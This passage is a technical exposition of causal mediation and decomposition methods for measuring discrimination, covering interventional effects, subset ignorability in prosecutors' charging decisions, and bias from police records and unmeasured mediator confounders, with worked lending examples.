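This works well for the construction firm if nothing connects strength with number of children. It works less well for a lender that uses income and neighbourhood, because the estimate for the acceptable block would include the path from income through neighbourhood, as Kundu and colleagues' composite effect does.

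## The case for estimating a different effect

Analysts who treat the mediators as a block or test for hidden causes must still assume cross-world independence. Some statisticians conclude that analysts should give up natural effects and estimate effects that an experiment could measure. They estimate how outcomes would change if a group's mediators followed a different distribution, for example if incomes in group 1 had the same distribution as incomes in group 0.

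### An assumption no experiment can check

In *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, Miles (2022) says that cross-world independence is controversial because no experiment can guarantee it and no data can refute it.

The knee surgery example from Andrews and Didelez follows a pattern that Robins and Richardson had described, in which an unmeasured cause U affects the mediator only when A is 0 and the outcome only when A is 1.

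One reply uses Pearl's structural model, in which the error terms are independent. If an analyst leaves U out of the graph, U becomes part of the error terms of both M and Y, and those terms are then correlated. On this view, the example shows only that the graph was incomplete, and the analyst must still list the common causes of M and Y, as usual. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* describes cross-world independence, in Pearl's account, as the missing assumption that lets an analyst combine separate experiments on the mediator and the outcome.

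For someone who accepts Pearl's model, the assumption is about as doubtful as any other claim that a graph is complete. But the analyst must rule out causes that would not act as confounders in either group, and no trial could reveal a missed cause. Andrews and Didelez want researchers to justify the assumption separately from the others, but concede that realistic violations of this kind are harder to imagine than post-treatment confounders.

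In *Sensitivity analysis for causal decomposition analysis*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection to natural indirect effects when A is race or sex. Such an effect might require setting a Black woman's education to the level she would have reached had she been born a white man. They find this strange to consider and prefer to use the education that white men actually have.

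### Drawing the mediator at random

An interventional effect replaces M(a), the profile a particular applicant would have in group a, with G(a), a random draw from the profiles that people with the same covariates would have in group a.

Interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0)) − Y(0, G(0))]

Interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))]

Miles traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Robins and credits the most popular version to VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins (2014). If A were a medicine, a two-stage trial could measure both effects. Researchers would first assign A at random and record everyone's mediator, then assign A again and give each person a mediator drawn from those records. For perceived race, they could measure the direct effect by sending a lender fictitious applications whose profiles follow group 0's distribution. The result would be an average of controlled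 direct effects, weighted by how common each profile is in group 0.

To estimate the effects without such a trial, an analyst needs positivity, consistency and three independence conditions:

1. Y(a, m) ⊥ A, given C.
2. M(a) ⊥ A, given C.
3. Y(a, m) ⊥ M, given A = a, C and L.

None of these assumptions involves two worlds at once. If there is no post-treatment confounder L, the mediation formula gives the interventional effects. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that an analyst who drops cross-world independence can keep the formulas by redefining the effects. For the lender with an 18-point gap, the interventional direct effect is therefore −10 points and the interventional indirect effect is −8 points. Under the same assumptions, the natural direct effect could be anywhere from −34 to +16 points.

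If there is a post-treatment confounder and the analyst has measured it, the formula becomes

E[Y(1, G(0))] = Σ_c Σₘ Σ_l E[Y | A = 1, L = l, M = m, C = c] × P(L = l | A = 1, C = c) × P(M = m | A = 0, C = c) × P(C = c).

Natural effects fail here because they depend on how L(0) and L(1) combine in the same person. The random draw removes this problem because the profile an applicant receives no longer depends on their own L(0).

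The lender in the earlier example approves group 1 applicants only if they have both a degree and a strong profile. There, 60% of people would have a degree if they were in group 0, and 40% would if they were in group 1. Nearly everyone with a degree has a strong profile, and almost nobody without one does. The natural version of the nested approval rate could be anything from zero to about 40%. The interventional version is about 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, because 40% of applicants have degrees and 60% of the profiles drawn from group 0 are strong.

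The third condition still rules out unmeasured common causes of the mediator and the outcome. If carefulness improves both finances and paperwork, and the analyst hasn't measured it, estimates of interventional effects are as biased as estimates of natural ones. The same is true if L is unmeasured. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, a study of Korean households, uses interventional effects because disease severity may be a post-treatment confounder, but its data don't include severity. It therefore describes the advantage over natural effects as "one of definition rather than of identification".

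Interventional effects also don't always add up to the real gap. Suppose the lender approves group 0 applicants with strong profiles whether or not they have degrees. It then approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, a gap of 20 points.

| Approval rate | Own profiles | Profiles drawn from group 0 | Profiles drawn from group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Group 1 | 40% | 24% | 16% |

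The interventional direct effect is 24 − 60 = −36 points and the indirect effect is 16 − 24 = −8, for a total of −44. The other 24 points arise because shuffling profiles within group 1 cuts its approval rate from 40% to 16%. The shuffling gives strong profiles to people without degrees, whom the lender refuses anyway, and weak ones to many graduates.

### Several mediators

Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, define interventional effects that add up to the total effect. For two mediators there are four: a direct effect, an effect through each mediator, and an effect of A on how strongly the two mediators depend on each other. The analyst doesn't need to know whether one mediator affects the other. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* uses this approach for four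 pregnancy complications that may lie between preeclampsia and a baby's death, and numbers them in an arbitrary order.

The method gives definite answers for the lender that approves only people with both a high income and a good credit score. High incomes are 20 points rarer in group 1 than in group 0 (40% against 60%), and good scores are 16 points rarer (42% against 58%). The analyst first changes the distribution of incomes while drawing scores separately from group 0, and then changes the distribution of scores while drawing incomes from group 1:

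Through income: (0.40 − 0.60) × 0.58 = −0.116

Through the score: (0.42 − 0.58) × 0.40 = −0.064

The direct effect is zero because the lender applies the same rule to everyone. The effect through dependence is also zero because, in both groups, the share of people with both a high income and a good score is 19.2 points higher than it would be if income and score were drawn separately. The parts add up to −18 points, which is the whole gap, and the analyst doesn't have to guess how many people would have high incomes whichever group they were in.

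But these effects don't correspond to the paths in the causal graph. The effect through the score includes any change in scores that lower incomes cause, which the effect through income leaves out. The order of switching still matters. If the analyst changes scores first, the effects are −8.4 points through income and −9.6 through the score, so the score is now the larger contributor.

Mittinty, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Effect decomposition through multiple causally non-ordered mediators*, point out that Vansteelandt and Daniel's exact split assumes no post-treatment confounders outside the set of mediators. They consider how to handle a confounder that the analyst wants to adjust for but not study. In their example, a Brazilian birth cohort, childhood poverty may cause gum disease through smoking and poor tooth-brushing. The confounder is poverty in adulthood, which is affected by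 childhood poverty and affects smoking, tooth-brushing and gum disease. One of their methods draws the mediators at random, as in the 2014 definition, so its effects add up to an interventional total effect instead of the real one.

### Asking how much of a gap would close

Causal decomposition analysis applies the same idea to group disparities without defining an effect of race at all. It compares the gap as it is with the gap that would remain if one group's mediators followed the other group's distribution. Write Y(m) for the outcome with only the mediator set, and let G(0) be a draw from the mediators observed in group 0 among people with the same C. Within each level of C,

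disparity reduction = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y(G(0)) | A = 1]

disparity remaining = E[Y(G(0)) | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0].

These always add up to the observed disparity. The analyst needs no condition on A, which matters because nobody can randomise race. Among people in the same group with the same C and L, however, the mediator must still be unrelated to the outcome they would have at any given mediator value.

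Park and colleagues apply the method to cardiovascular health in a US survey. Black women scored 0.965 points lower than white men, or 0.42 standard deviations, after adjustment for age and genetic vulnerability. Giving Black women the same distribution of education as white men would close an estimated 37.3% of the gap. This estimate treats childhood poverty and childhood abuse as post-treatment confounders, and leaving them out raises the estimate to 50.2%.

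The disparity remaining does not measure discrimination. In the linear version of the model, it includes the effects of childhood poverty and abuse on health that bypass education. For a lender, it would include any reward for having a degree and the influence of anything else outside the chosen mediator. Choosing C also involves a value judgement, since Park and colleagues use C for characteristics, such as age, that they think can fairly account for differences.

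Giving a group better mediators at random can also widen a gap. The lender that requires both a degree and a strong profile approves 40% of group 1, but would approve only 24% if their profiles were drawn at random from group 0. The gap would grow from 20 points to 36, even though group 0 has more strong profiles. This happens because the random draw takes strong profiles away from some graduates, which a real programme to improve people's credit wouldn't do. The example is extreme because degrees and profiles are almost perfectly correlated, but it shows that a random draw can be a poor model of a policy.

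Park and colleagues also work out how an unmeasured confounder U would affect the results. If the relationships are linear, the bias in the disparity reduction is

(group difference in M) × (difference in U per unit of M) × (effect of U on Y).

The bias in the disparity remaining is the same size with the opposite sign. In the health study, the group difference in education is 1.736 units. Suppose U is perceived discrimination and lowers health by 0.993 points, as much as a unit of education improves it for white men. To eliminate the estimated reduction, the share of people who perceive discrimination would have to differ by 20.8 percentage points for each unit of education, since 1.736 × 0.208 × 0.993 ≈ 0.36. Park and colleagues consider this difference implausibly large. If it were that large, the disparity remaining would rise to the full 0.965. They also report a "robustness value",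 the strength a confounder would need if it were equally related to the mediator and the outcome.

Other findings are less robust. In *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions*, Shen, Visoki and Barzilay (2024) examine whether more parental support would reduce the disparity in suicidal thoughts between sexual minority youth and their peers. They find a small effect that is sensitive to unmeasured confounding.

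Changing one mediator at a time can't show what several reforms would achieve together. In *Causal Decomposition Analysis with Synergistic Interventions*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore extend the method to two interventions in sequence. Using a study of US high school students, they ask how racial gaps in maths scores would change if Black, Hispanic and white students were equally likely to attend high-performing schools and to take Algebra I by ninth grade. Their proof assumes there is no unmeasured confounding at either step, so hidden causes of both school choice and course enrolment matter.

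The "triply robust" estimator in *Causal Decomposition Analysis with Synergistic Interventions* combines three ways of calculating the answer and should work in large samples if any one of them uses correct models. In the paper's simulations, the true value was 0.385. With 2,000 people and conventional regression models, the average error was below 0.03 when one set of models was correct, but 0.26 when all were wrong. With 500 or 1,000 people, it was about 0.2 or more even when one set was correct. For the real gap between Black and white students, the estimated reduction was 0.096 with conventional regressions and about twice as large, 0.185 to 0.191, with machine learning, before any allowance for hidden causes.

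### An indirect effect that nobody experiences

Miles's main objection is that an interventional indirect effect can be large even when the mediator transmits no effect for any individual. Suppose half of all people would grow up in a certain district if they belonged to group 1, but none would if they belonged to group 0. Nearly everyone from the district has a weak profile, and nearly everyone else would have a strong one in either group. A lender approves all group 0 applicants. In group 1, it refuses everyone from the district and approves the rest only if their profiles are strong.

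Group membership changes the profile only for people who would grow up in the district, and the profile can change the decision only for everyone else, so the natural indirect effect is zero. But if group 1 applicants received profiles drawn at random from group 0, nearly all the profiles would be strong and the lender would approve about half of the applicants. If the profiles were drawn from group 1 instead, only half would be strong and the lender would approve about a quarter. The interventional indirect effect is therefore −25 points, the limit that Miles's own counterexample approaches.

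VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated such cases but thought they would occur only in "extremely unusual settings", because the people whose mediator responds to A must be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles replies that ruling this out requires another assumption. Even assuming some overlap between the two groups doesn't ensure that the interventional effect has the right sign when everyone's individual effect has the same sign. Most of the stronger assumptions that solve the problem also identify the natural effect, so the interventional effect loses its main advantage. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) proposes a third option, which alters the information passing along the arrows of the graph instead of the variables themselves. This approach aims to avoid both Miles's problem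 and the failure of the effects to add up.

The −25 points is still a correct answer to a question about reassigning profiles, but a court would be wrong to read it as the part of the disparity that arose through applicants' finances.

### The New York mortgage study

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) estimates interventional effects from a random sample of 30,000 of 89,465 mortgage applications made in New York State in 2022. In the full set, lenders refused 17.0% of the 6,744 Black applicants and 9.5% of the 82,721 white applicants. The mediators are debt relative to income, loan size relative to the property's value, income and credit score. Positive estimates mean more refusals.

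| Effect of being Black on refusals | Estimate, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 7.9 | |
| Interventional direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Interventional indirect | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |

Rajamanickam argues that sequential ignorability fails for credit data because unmeasured causes, such as inherited wealth and neighbourhood disinvestment, affect both finances and decisions. Rajamanickam still claims to identify interventional effects, assuming only positivity and the first two of the three independence conditions, and describes the 1.9 points as a "conservative lower bound" on direct discrimination.

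The proof contains an error. It needs the average outcome if everyone had profile m, and obtains it as follows:

E[Y(a, m) | C] = E[Y(a, m) | A = a, C] = E[Y | A = a, M = m, C].

The first equality follows from the condition on A. Rajamanickam justifies the second by consistency and positivity. But consistency allows an analyst to replace Y(a, m) with Y only among people whose profile actually is m, so the second equality skips a step:

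E[Y(a, m) | A = a, C] = E[Y(a, m) | A = a, M = m, C].

This holds only if people with profile m would fare the same at that profile as everyone else in their group would. The proof therefore assumes no unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding, which is the condition the study claims to drop.

A simple example shows the consequences. Assign A at random, let U be an unmeasured variable with a standard normal distribution, independent of A, and set

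M = A − U
Y = U.

Neither A nor M affects Y, so every total, direct and indirect effect is zero, whether natural or interventional. The example also satisfies all of the study's conditions. Since U = A − M, the average of Y among people with A = a and M = m is a − m. The average of M is 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. The study's formulas then give

direct effect = average of (1 − M) − (0 − M) over group 0 = +1

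indirect effect = average of (1 − M) over group 1 − average of (1 − M) over group 0 = 0 − 1 = −1.

The formulas give wrong answers because they compare people with the same M. To have the same M as someone in group 0, a person in group 1 must have a U that is 1 higher, and the formulas count this difference as an effect of A. The errors in the direct and indirect effects cancel in the total, so a correct total doesn't show that either effect is correct. If Y is a yes-or-no decision, with refusal whenever U is above zero, the formulas give a direct effect of +34 percentage points and an indirect effect of −34.

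The claim about a lower bound fails in the same example. It assumes that greater financial distress never makes refusal less likely for anyone, and that distress tends to be higher in group 1. Both assumptions hold here if M measures distress, but the supposed lower bound is +1, which is higher than the true natural direct effect of 0.

Estimating interventional effects correctly wouldn't make the bound valid. The lender that wants degrees from group 1 also satisfies both assumptions, and its interventional direct effect is 36 extra refusals per 100 applicants. But its natural direct effect is 20 if everyone who would get a degree in group 1 would also get one in group 0.

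The direction of the bias depends on the hidden cause. Neighbourhood disinvestment probably worsens finances and increases refusals, which would make the estimated direct effect too low. Self-employment could make it too high, if self-employed applicants report higher incomes but lenders refuse them more often because they struggle to document their earnings. The study's assumptions don't exclude that case, so the estimate of 1.9 could be too high or too low. Even without confounding, the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

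Rajamanickam includes a sensitivity analysis based on the E-value, which is how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to be related to both race and refusal to explain away the direct effect. The E-value is 1.68 as a risk ratio, below the 2.0 that the study associates with robustness. By the same formula, a risk ratio of about 1.1 would be enough to explain away the lower end of the interval. But the analysis covers only common causes of race and refusal, not the common causes of finances and refusal that the proof doesn't account for.

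The credit scores cause a separate problem because Rajamanickam had to impute them, using the interest rate for approved loans and the lender's stated reasons for refusal for rejected applications. The mediator therefore depends partly on the outcome. Rajamanickam treats the resulting error as random noise that would probably shrink the indirect effect, but an error that depends on the lender's decision can also inflate it. If a lender refused Black applicants because of their race and cited their credit history as a pretext, the applicants' imputed scores would be lower, and the analysis could count the discrimination as an indirect effect.

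## The case for asking about one decision at a time

The methods described so far try to trace the influence of group membership through income, credit history and other mediators, so hidden causes of those mediators can bias the results. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022) ask only whether a single decision-maker would have decided differently after perceiving someone of another race or sex in an otherwise identical case.

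As in Greiner and Rubin's proposal, A is the group membership the decision-maker perceives, so a loan applicant's income, education and credit score become background facts in C. The analyst can then adjust for education, even though lifelong group membership may have affected it. The analyst has no indirect effect to estimate and so doesn't need to assume cross-world independence.

The main example is a prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone a police officer has arrested. The prosecutor first reads the officer's report and the person's criminal record. The researcher has files on arrested people but none on people the officer let go.

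The officer's perception of the suspect's race can affect the arrest and the report, but the prosecutor's perception can affect only the charge, because the arrest and the report come before it. An ideal experiment would change the stated race in randomly chosen reports before the prosecutor read them. One study came close to this by masking race in the files prosecutors used for real decisions, and another by giving prosecutors fictional cases with the suspect's race varied at random.

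### Identifying the effect

Let A be the race the prosecutor perceives, let M be 1 for people the police arrested, and let Y be 1 if the prosecutor brings charges. The second-stage effect is the average effect of the prosecutor's perception among arrested people:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | M = 1].

To estimate it, Gaebler and colleagues assume subset ignorability, which they define as

Y(a) ⊥ A, given C and M = 1, for a = 0 and a = 1.

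Among arrested people whose cases have the same measured features, those actually perceived as Black and those actually perceived as white would have to be charged at the same rate if the prosecutor had perceived them all as white. The same must hold if the prosecutor had perceived them all as Black.

The analyst also needs overlap, or positivity among arrested people. Overlap fails if, for example, police arrest only Black people for some offence. The analyst can drop those offences, but the estimate then applies only to the remaining cases.

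The proof is shorter than the one for natural effects. Each line below equals E[Y(1) | M = 1].

1. Σ_c E[Y(1) | C = c, M = 1] × P(C = c | M = 1). This sorts arrested people by the features of their cases.
2. Σ_c E[Y(1) | A = 1, C = c, M = 1] × P(C = c | M = 1). Subset ignorability lets the analyst look only at people the prosecutor perceived as belonging to group 1.
3. Σ_c E[Y | A = 1, C = c, M = 1] × P(C = c | M = 1). By consistency, observed charges replace potential ones.

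The same steps give E[Y(0) | M = 1], and subtracting it gives the effect. In practice, the analyst compares charging rates between groups within each type of case, then averages the differences, weighting each type by how common it is. Researchers have long called this comparison "benchmark analysis". For the lender with the 18-point gap, approval is 10 points lower for group 1 at either financial profile, so the second-stage effect is −10 points.

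That is the same quantity as the natural direct effect, but it needs a different justification. The analyst has to account for what the decision-maker considered, but not for how each applicant came to have a particular profile. A credit score may have many causes, and the analyst does not need to measure those that influence the loan officer only through the file.

A missing factor biases the estimate if it influences the decision and differs between the groups among otherwise similar cases. This would happen if prosecutors read witness statements that the analyst didn't have, and such statements were more common in white suspects' cases. Carefulness can still bias the estimate for the lender. Even if the groups are equally careful overall, among people with equally strong profiles, those in group 1 may be more careful because they had more obstacles to overcome. If the lender rewards good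 paperwork, the analyst needs data on the quality of each applicant's paperwork.

### Why sequential ignorability is stronger

In an appendix, Gaebler and colleagues prove that sequential ignorability implies subset ignorability but not the reverse. To compare the two, they treat arrest as the mediator M and let a single variable A affect both the arrest and the charge.

1. The condition on A implies that Y(a, m) is independent of A, given C.
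2. The condition on M makes Y(a, m) independent of M, given A and C.
3. Together, these make Y(a, m) independent of A and M jointly, given C.
4. Y(a, m) is therefore independent of A among people with the same M and C. Setting both m and M to 1 gives subset ignorability.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose a prosecutor charges everyone the police arrest. Subset ignorability holds, because the charge never varies and so can't be related to race. But suppose also that police would arrest everyone in group 1 and only half of group 0, perhaps because of where they patrol. If the data don't include patrols, the condition on A fails.

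The ordinary prosecutor case is similar. The files may contain everything that influenced the charge but not everything the officer saw on the street. An analyst could then defend subset ignorability but not sequential ignorability. With only the weaker assumption, the analyst learns nothing about discrimination in the arrest or about indirect effects.

### A simulated prosecutor

Gaebler and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated population in which 30% of people are Black. In this population, 40% of Black people and 30% of white people have a drug conviction, and officers see 20% of Black people and 30% of white people taking part in a drug deal. Officers are more likely to arrest people they see dealing and more likely to arrest Black people. In their reports, they are also 10 percentage points more likely to describe a Black arrestee as dealing, whatever that person did.

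In the simulation by Gaebler and colleagues, the prosecutor's chance of bringing charges starts at 20%. It rises by 40 percentage points for a past conviction, 20 for a report of dealing, and a further amount if the arrested person is Black. They gave this last amount, which is the true second-stage effect, five values from 20 to 40 points. They did the same for discrimination in arrests, which made 25 settings, and generated 10,000 datasets of 100,000 people for each.

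| Data available to the analyst | Average estimate | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Race, conviction and police report | Correct | 94% to 96% |
| Race and conviction only | Too low in every setting | 1% to 30% |

Estimates that don't adjust for the report are too low. Black arrestees are less likely to have been dealing, so their reports are less incriminating on average, which partly hides the prosecutor's harsher treatment of them.

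The coverage figures make the error look larger than it is. According to the simulation's equations, leaving out the report lowers the estimate by only about 1.6 to 2.2 points, while the true effect is at least 20 points. The intervals are very narrow because each dataset contains more than 20,000 arrests, so even this small error makes them miss the true effect often. The error is largest when arrests are most discriminatory. Discrimination by the officer therefore makes the estimate worse only when the analyst doesn't have the report.

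The simulation can't show how often real files are complete, because its prosecutor considers only race, convictions and the report. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that a real prosecutor might also respond to forensic evidence or even the time of day.

### Charging decisions in one county

They then applied the method to felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They adjusted for criminal history, the alleged offence, the place and time of the incident, and details such as whether a weapon was involved or whether body-camera footage existed.

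| | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 25,918 | 34,871 |
| Unadjusted charging rates | Black 51%, white 50% | Men 51%, women 45% |
| Estimated second-stage effect | −0.008 (Black minus white) | 0.025 (men minus women) |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.018 to 0.002 | 0.014 to 0.037 |

Prosecutors charged Black people 0.8 percentage points less often than white people in similar cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They charged men 2.5 points more often than women in similar cases. Overlap looked satisfactory, since few cases had features that almost guaranteed the person's race or sex.

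The data left out forensic evidence, so Gaebler and colleagues doubt that subset ignorability holds exactly. They used a method by Cinelli and Hazlett to calculate how much an omitted factor could change each estimate. The size of that change depends on how much of the leftover variation in the charge and in race or sex the factor explains. As in the sensitivity analysis for mediators, measured variables help in judging how strong an omitted factor could plausibly be.

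An omitted factor as strong as criminal history could not reverse the sign of either estimate. One as strong as the alleged offence could reverse the sign for race and might come close to doing so for sex. In the most extreme comparison, an omitted factor as strong as all the measured variables combined, excluding the offence, could push the estimate for race above 13 points.

Gaebler and colleagues conclude that perceived race and sex have limited effects on charging in this county. The estimate for race is so close to zero that its sign could easily reverse, so the possible size of the effect matters more than its direction. The confidence interval rules out an effect of even one point against Black people, but only if the case files omit nothing important.

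Results elsewhere are mixed. Gaebler and colleagues cite a study of San Francisco prosecutors that also found little evidence of discrimination in charging. But Rehavi and Starr studied nearly 40,000 people in the federal system and found that charges carrying mandatory minimum sentences were a main source of the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences.

### The people missing from police records

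*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) argues that records of police stops give a misleading picture of what happens after the stop. If officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop, the minority and white civilians in the records are not comparable, even if race was as good as random when the officers first saw them.

Suppose officers see 100 minority civilians and 100 white civilians. In each group, 20 are committing assault and 80 are jaywalking. The officers stop everyone committing assault, but the only jaywalkers they stop are minority civilians. The table shows how often they would use force after a stop.

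| Behaviour | Minority civilian | White civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 60% | 50% |
| Jaywalking | 20% | 10% |

Officers used force in 28 of 100 recorded stops of minority civilians and 10 of 20 recorded stops of white civilians. They appear 22 percentage points less likely to use force against minority civilians, although they are 10 points more likely to use it against them for the same behaviour.

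If the records describe the behaviour, the analyst can compare assaults with assaults and find the 10-point difference. But Knox and colleagues worry about factors the records don't capture, such as an officer's suspicion or sense of threat, which can lead to both a stop and the use of force. They find it "highly implausible" that measured variables would account for all such factors, and note that officers have legal reasons to distort their reports.

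"Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing" reanalysed about 5 million stops in New York City from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that ignored racial bias in who gets stopped implied that police had handcuffed 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of their race, while the corrected estimate was about 56,000. The correction also raised the estimated share of force against Black and Hispanic civilians that was discriminatory from 10% to 39%. These corrections depend on earlier research that estimated how many stops were discriminatory, and they still assume that race is as good as random given the recorded circumstances.

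The corrected figures also measure something broader than the second-stage effect, because they include all force against people whom officers would not have stopped if they had been white. In the example, race accounts for 18 of the 28 uses of force against minority civilians on this broader measure, but only 10 on the second-stage measure, which takes the stops as given.

Gaebler and colleagues reply that, in the prosecutor case, the arrest that selects people into the data happens before the prosecutor perceives their race, so that perception can't have influenced the arrest. On their account, the remaining danger is omitted variables.

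In August 2020, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo answered an early version of this argument in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. They call subset ignorability a "knife-edge" condition. If race is random at the start and officers stop nobody just for being white, the condition requires officers to be equally ready to use force in assault and jaywalking cases. If the groups already differ at the start, selection bias must exactly cancel omitted variable bias. Even an experiment that randomly assigned civilians to encounters could not guarantee that the condition holds.

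An example in Gaebler and colleagues' appendix supports part of this objection. In it, race is random, and police would arrest everyone if they were Black but only half of people if they were white. The prosecutor charges everyone in the records, so the comparison finds no discrimination. But police arrested some of these people only because they were Black, and the records can't show whether the prosecutor would still have charged them if he or she had perceived them as white. Depending on the answer, the true second-stage effect could be anything from zero to 33 percentage points.

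But the balance doesn't have to be a coincidence. Knox and colleagues accept that the bias disappears if race doesn't affect stops, if suspicion doesn't affect stops, or if suspicion doesn't affect the later decision. If a prosecutor learns of the officer's suspicion only from the report, that suspicion has no remaining influence on the charge once the analyst adjusts for the report. The objection is much stronger when the decision-maker relies on impressions that never enter the file.

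### When one person makes both decisions

An officer who stops someone and then uses force has usually perceived the person's race once, before making either decision. It is hard to imagine changing that perception between the two decisions, and the officer's suspicion carries over from the stop to the use of force. Gaebler and colleagues describe a possible exception, in which an officer glimpses a driver's skin tone and then sees a name on the licence that suggests a different race. They concede that discrimination by a single decision-maker is difficult to measure, particularly in the use of force.

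Even where the effect makes sense, it covers only encounters that led to a stop, as *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) points out. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* warns that effects restricted to detained people can differ greatly from more familiar causal effects. It proposes estimating a risk ratio instead, which needs weaker assumptions. Its reanalysis of the New York data suggests that ignoring selection may severely understate the disparity in police violence.

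*Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) deals with selection and hidden differences between encounters together. The analyst assumes a level of discrimination in stops, uses it to address selection, and then calculates how hidden differences could change the conclusion. Repeating this for several levels of discrimination shows how much a finding about force depends on what happened before the stop.

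The same difficulty can arise in lending. If a loan officer meets an applicant, writes notes and then makes the decision, the notes come after the officer's perception of race. Adjusting for the notes could hide discrimination, because a biased officer may write harsher ones. If a second officer decides from the notes alone, the notes are background facts for that officer's decision.

### What a null result leaves out

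Treating earlier events as background facts removes any discrimination in them from the estimate. In the simulation, officers are 10 points more likely to report dealing when the arrestee is Black, and such a report raises the chance of a charge by 20 points. Slanted police reports therefore raise the charging rate for Black arrestees by 2 points. The second-stage effect excludes those 2 points, because the prosecutor would treat a white person with the same report the same way. It also excludes discrimination that contributed to a criminal record. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss the same prosecutor example and doubt that perceptions of race can be separated so cleanly from perceptions of the other facts in a file.

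A null result for the charging decision does not rule out a large disparity among the people charged, as the county's drug cases show. Of 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession involving Black or white people, prosecutors charged 748, at nearly identical rates for the two groups. But 464 of those 748 cases, or 62%, involved a Black person, far above the Black share of the county's population. Gaebler and colleagues say this disparity would be an unjustified disparate impact to the extent that prosecuting drug crimes does not serve the community's goals.

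A researcher who wants to include discrimination in arrests can start the analysis earlier, with the officer's perception as A. The arrest is then again a consequence of A, and the researcher needs data on people the officer stopped but didn't arrest. This still leaves out earlier decisions, such as sending patrols to a neighbourhood because of its racial composition.

In *Racial bias as a multi-stage, multi-actor problem*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2023) examine a longer chain of decisions about pretrial detention. They found that the agency advising the courts recommended detention more often for Black defendants than for white defendants of similar risk, but found no evidence that this led to different release rates. Overall, conventional tests for disparate treatment gave weaker evidence of discrimination than the broader analysis did.

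## Does the bias grow with the number of mediators?

Gaebler and colleagues avoid the problem of hidden causes of the mediators by not estimating indirect effects. For an analyst who still wants to estimate them, adding mediators can increase or reduce the bias. Each added mediator can bring its own hidden causes, but a larger block of mediators also leaves fewer causes outside it. In a linear model, the bias depends on how strongly hidden causes affect the mediators and the decision, how strongly group membership affects the same mediators, and whether the mediators share their hidden causes.

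### A formula for the bias

Take a made-up lender that charges different interest rates. Y is the rate in percentage points above a base rate, and the k mediators measure financial weakness, such as debt and missed payments. No mediator affects another. The hidden cause U is disorganisation, which makes people's finances worse and also leads to late paperwork, for which the lender charges more. Both groups are equally disorganised, and A is as good as random. For each mediator j,

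Mⱼ = aⱼA + lⱼU + eⱼ

Y = tA + Σ bⱼMⱼ + gU + error.

U and every eⱼ have variance 1 and are unrelated to one another. The true direct effect is t, and the true indirect effect is Σ aⱼbⱼ. The bias arises when an analyst without data on U regresses Y on A and the mediators.

1. Subtracting the effect of group membership from each mediator leaves Mⱼ − aⱼA = lⱼU + eⱼ, which contains information about U.
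2. The best linear prediction of U from these remainders is Σ lⱼ(Mⱼ − aⱼA) / (1 + Σ lⱼ²).
3. The regression attributes the predictable part of gU to the variables that predict it. The coefficient on each Mⱼ is therefore too high by g × lⱼ / (1 + Σ lⱼ²), and the coefficient on A is too low by g × Σ aⱼlⱼ / (1 + Σ lⱼ²).
4. Multiplying each mediator's error by aⱼ and adding up gives the error in the indirect effect:

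bias = g × Σ aⱼlⱼ / (1 + Σ lⱼ²).

The direct effect is too low by the same amount, so the total effect is correct. Statisticians call the rule behind step 3 Cochran's formula, and economists call it the omitted-variable bias formula. Zhang and Ding (2022), in *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, extend it to several mediators and to hidden causes that also affect A. In that case the total effect can be wrong too.

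The mediators' own effects on the decision, bⱼ, don't appear in the formula. If g is zero, the bias is zero for any number of mediators, which is why numeracy did not bias the estimate for the block of income and credit score.

Suppose group 1 is half a unit worse on every mediator (a = 0.5), a unit of disorganisation also makes each mediator half a unit worse (l = 0.5), and the lender adds 0.4 points to the rate for each unit of disorganisation (g = 0.4). The lender also charges members of group 1 an extra 0.15 points directly. The table compares a single hidden cause shared by all the mediators with a separate hidden cause for each mediator, where each separate cause adds 0.4 points per unit to the rate.

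| Number of mediators, k | Bias, shared cause | Estimated direct effect | Bias, separate causes | Estimated direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.29 | −0.14 | 0.80 | −0.65 |

With two mediators, the direct discrimination has all but vanished from the estimates. With five, the lender appears to favour group 1.

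The bias from a shared cause levels off as mediators are added and never exceeds 0.40 points. Someone who is one unit more disorganised is half a unit worse on every mediator, and members of group 1 are also half a unit worse on average than members of group 0. As mediators are added, group 1's finances therefore look more like those of people who are one unit more disorganised. At most, the regression counts the whole effect of one unit of disorganisation, 0.40 points, as an effect of those finances.

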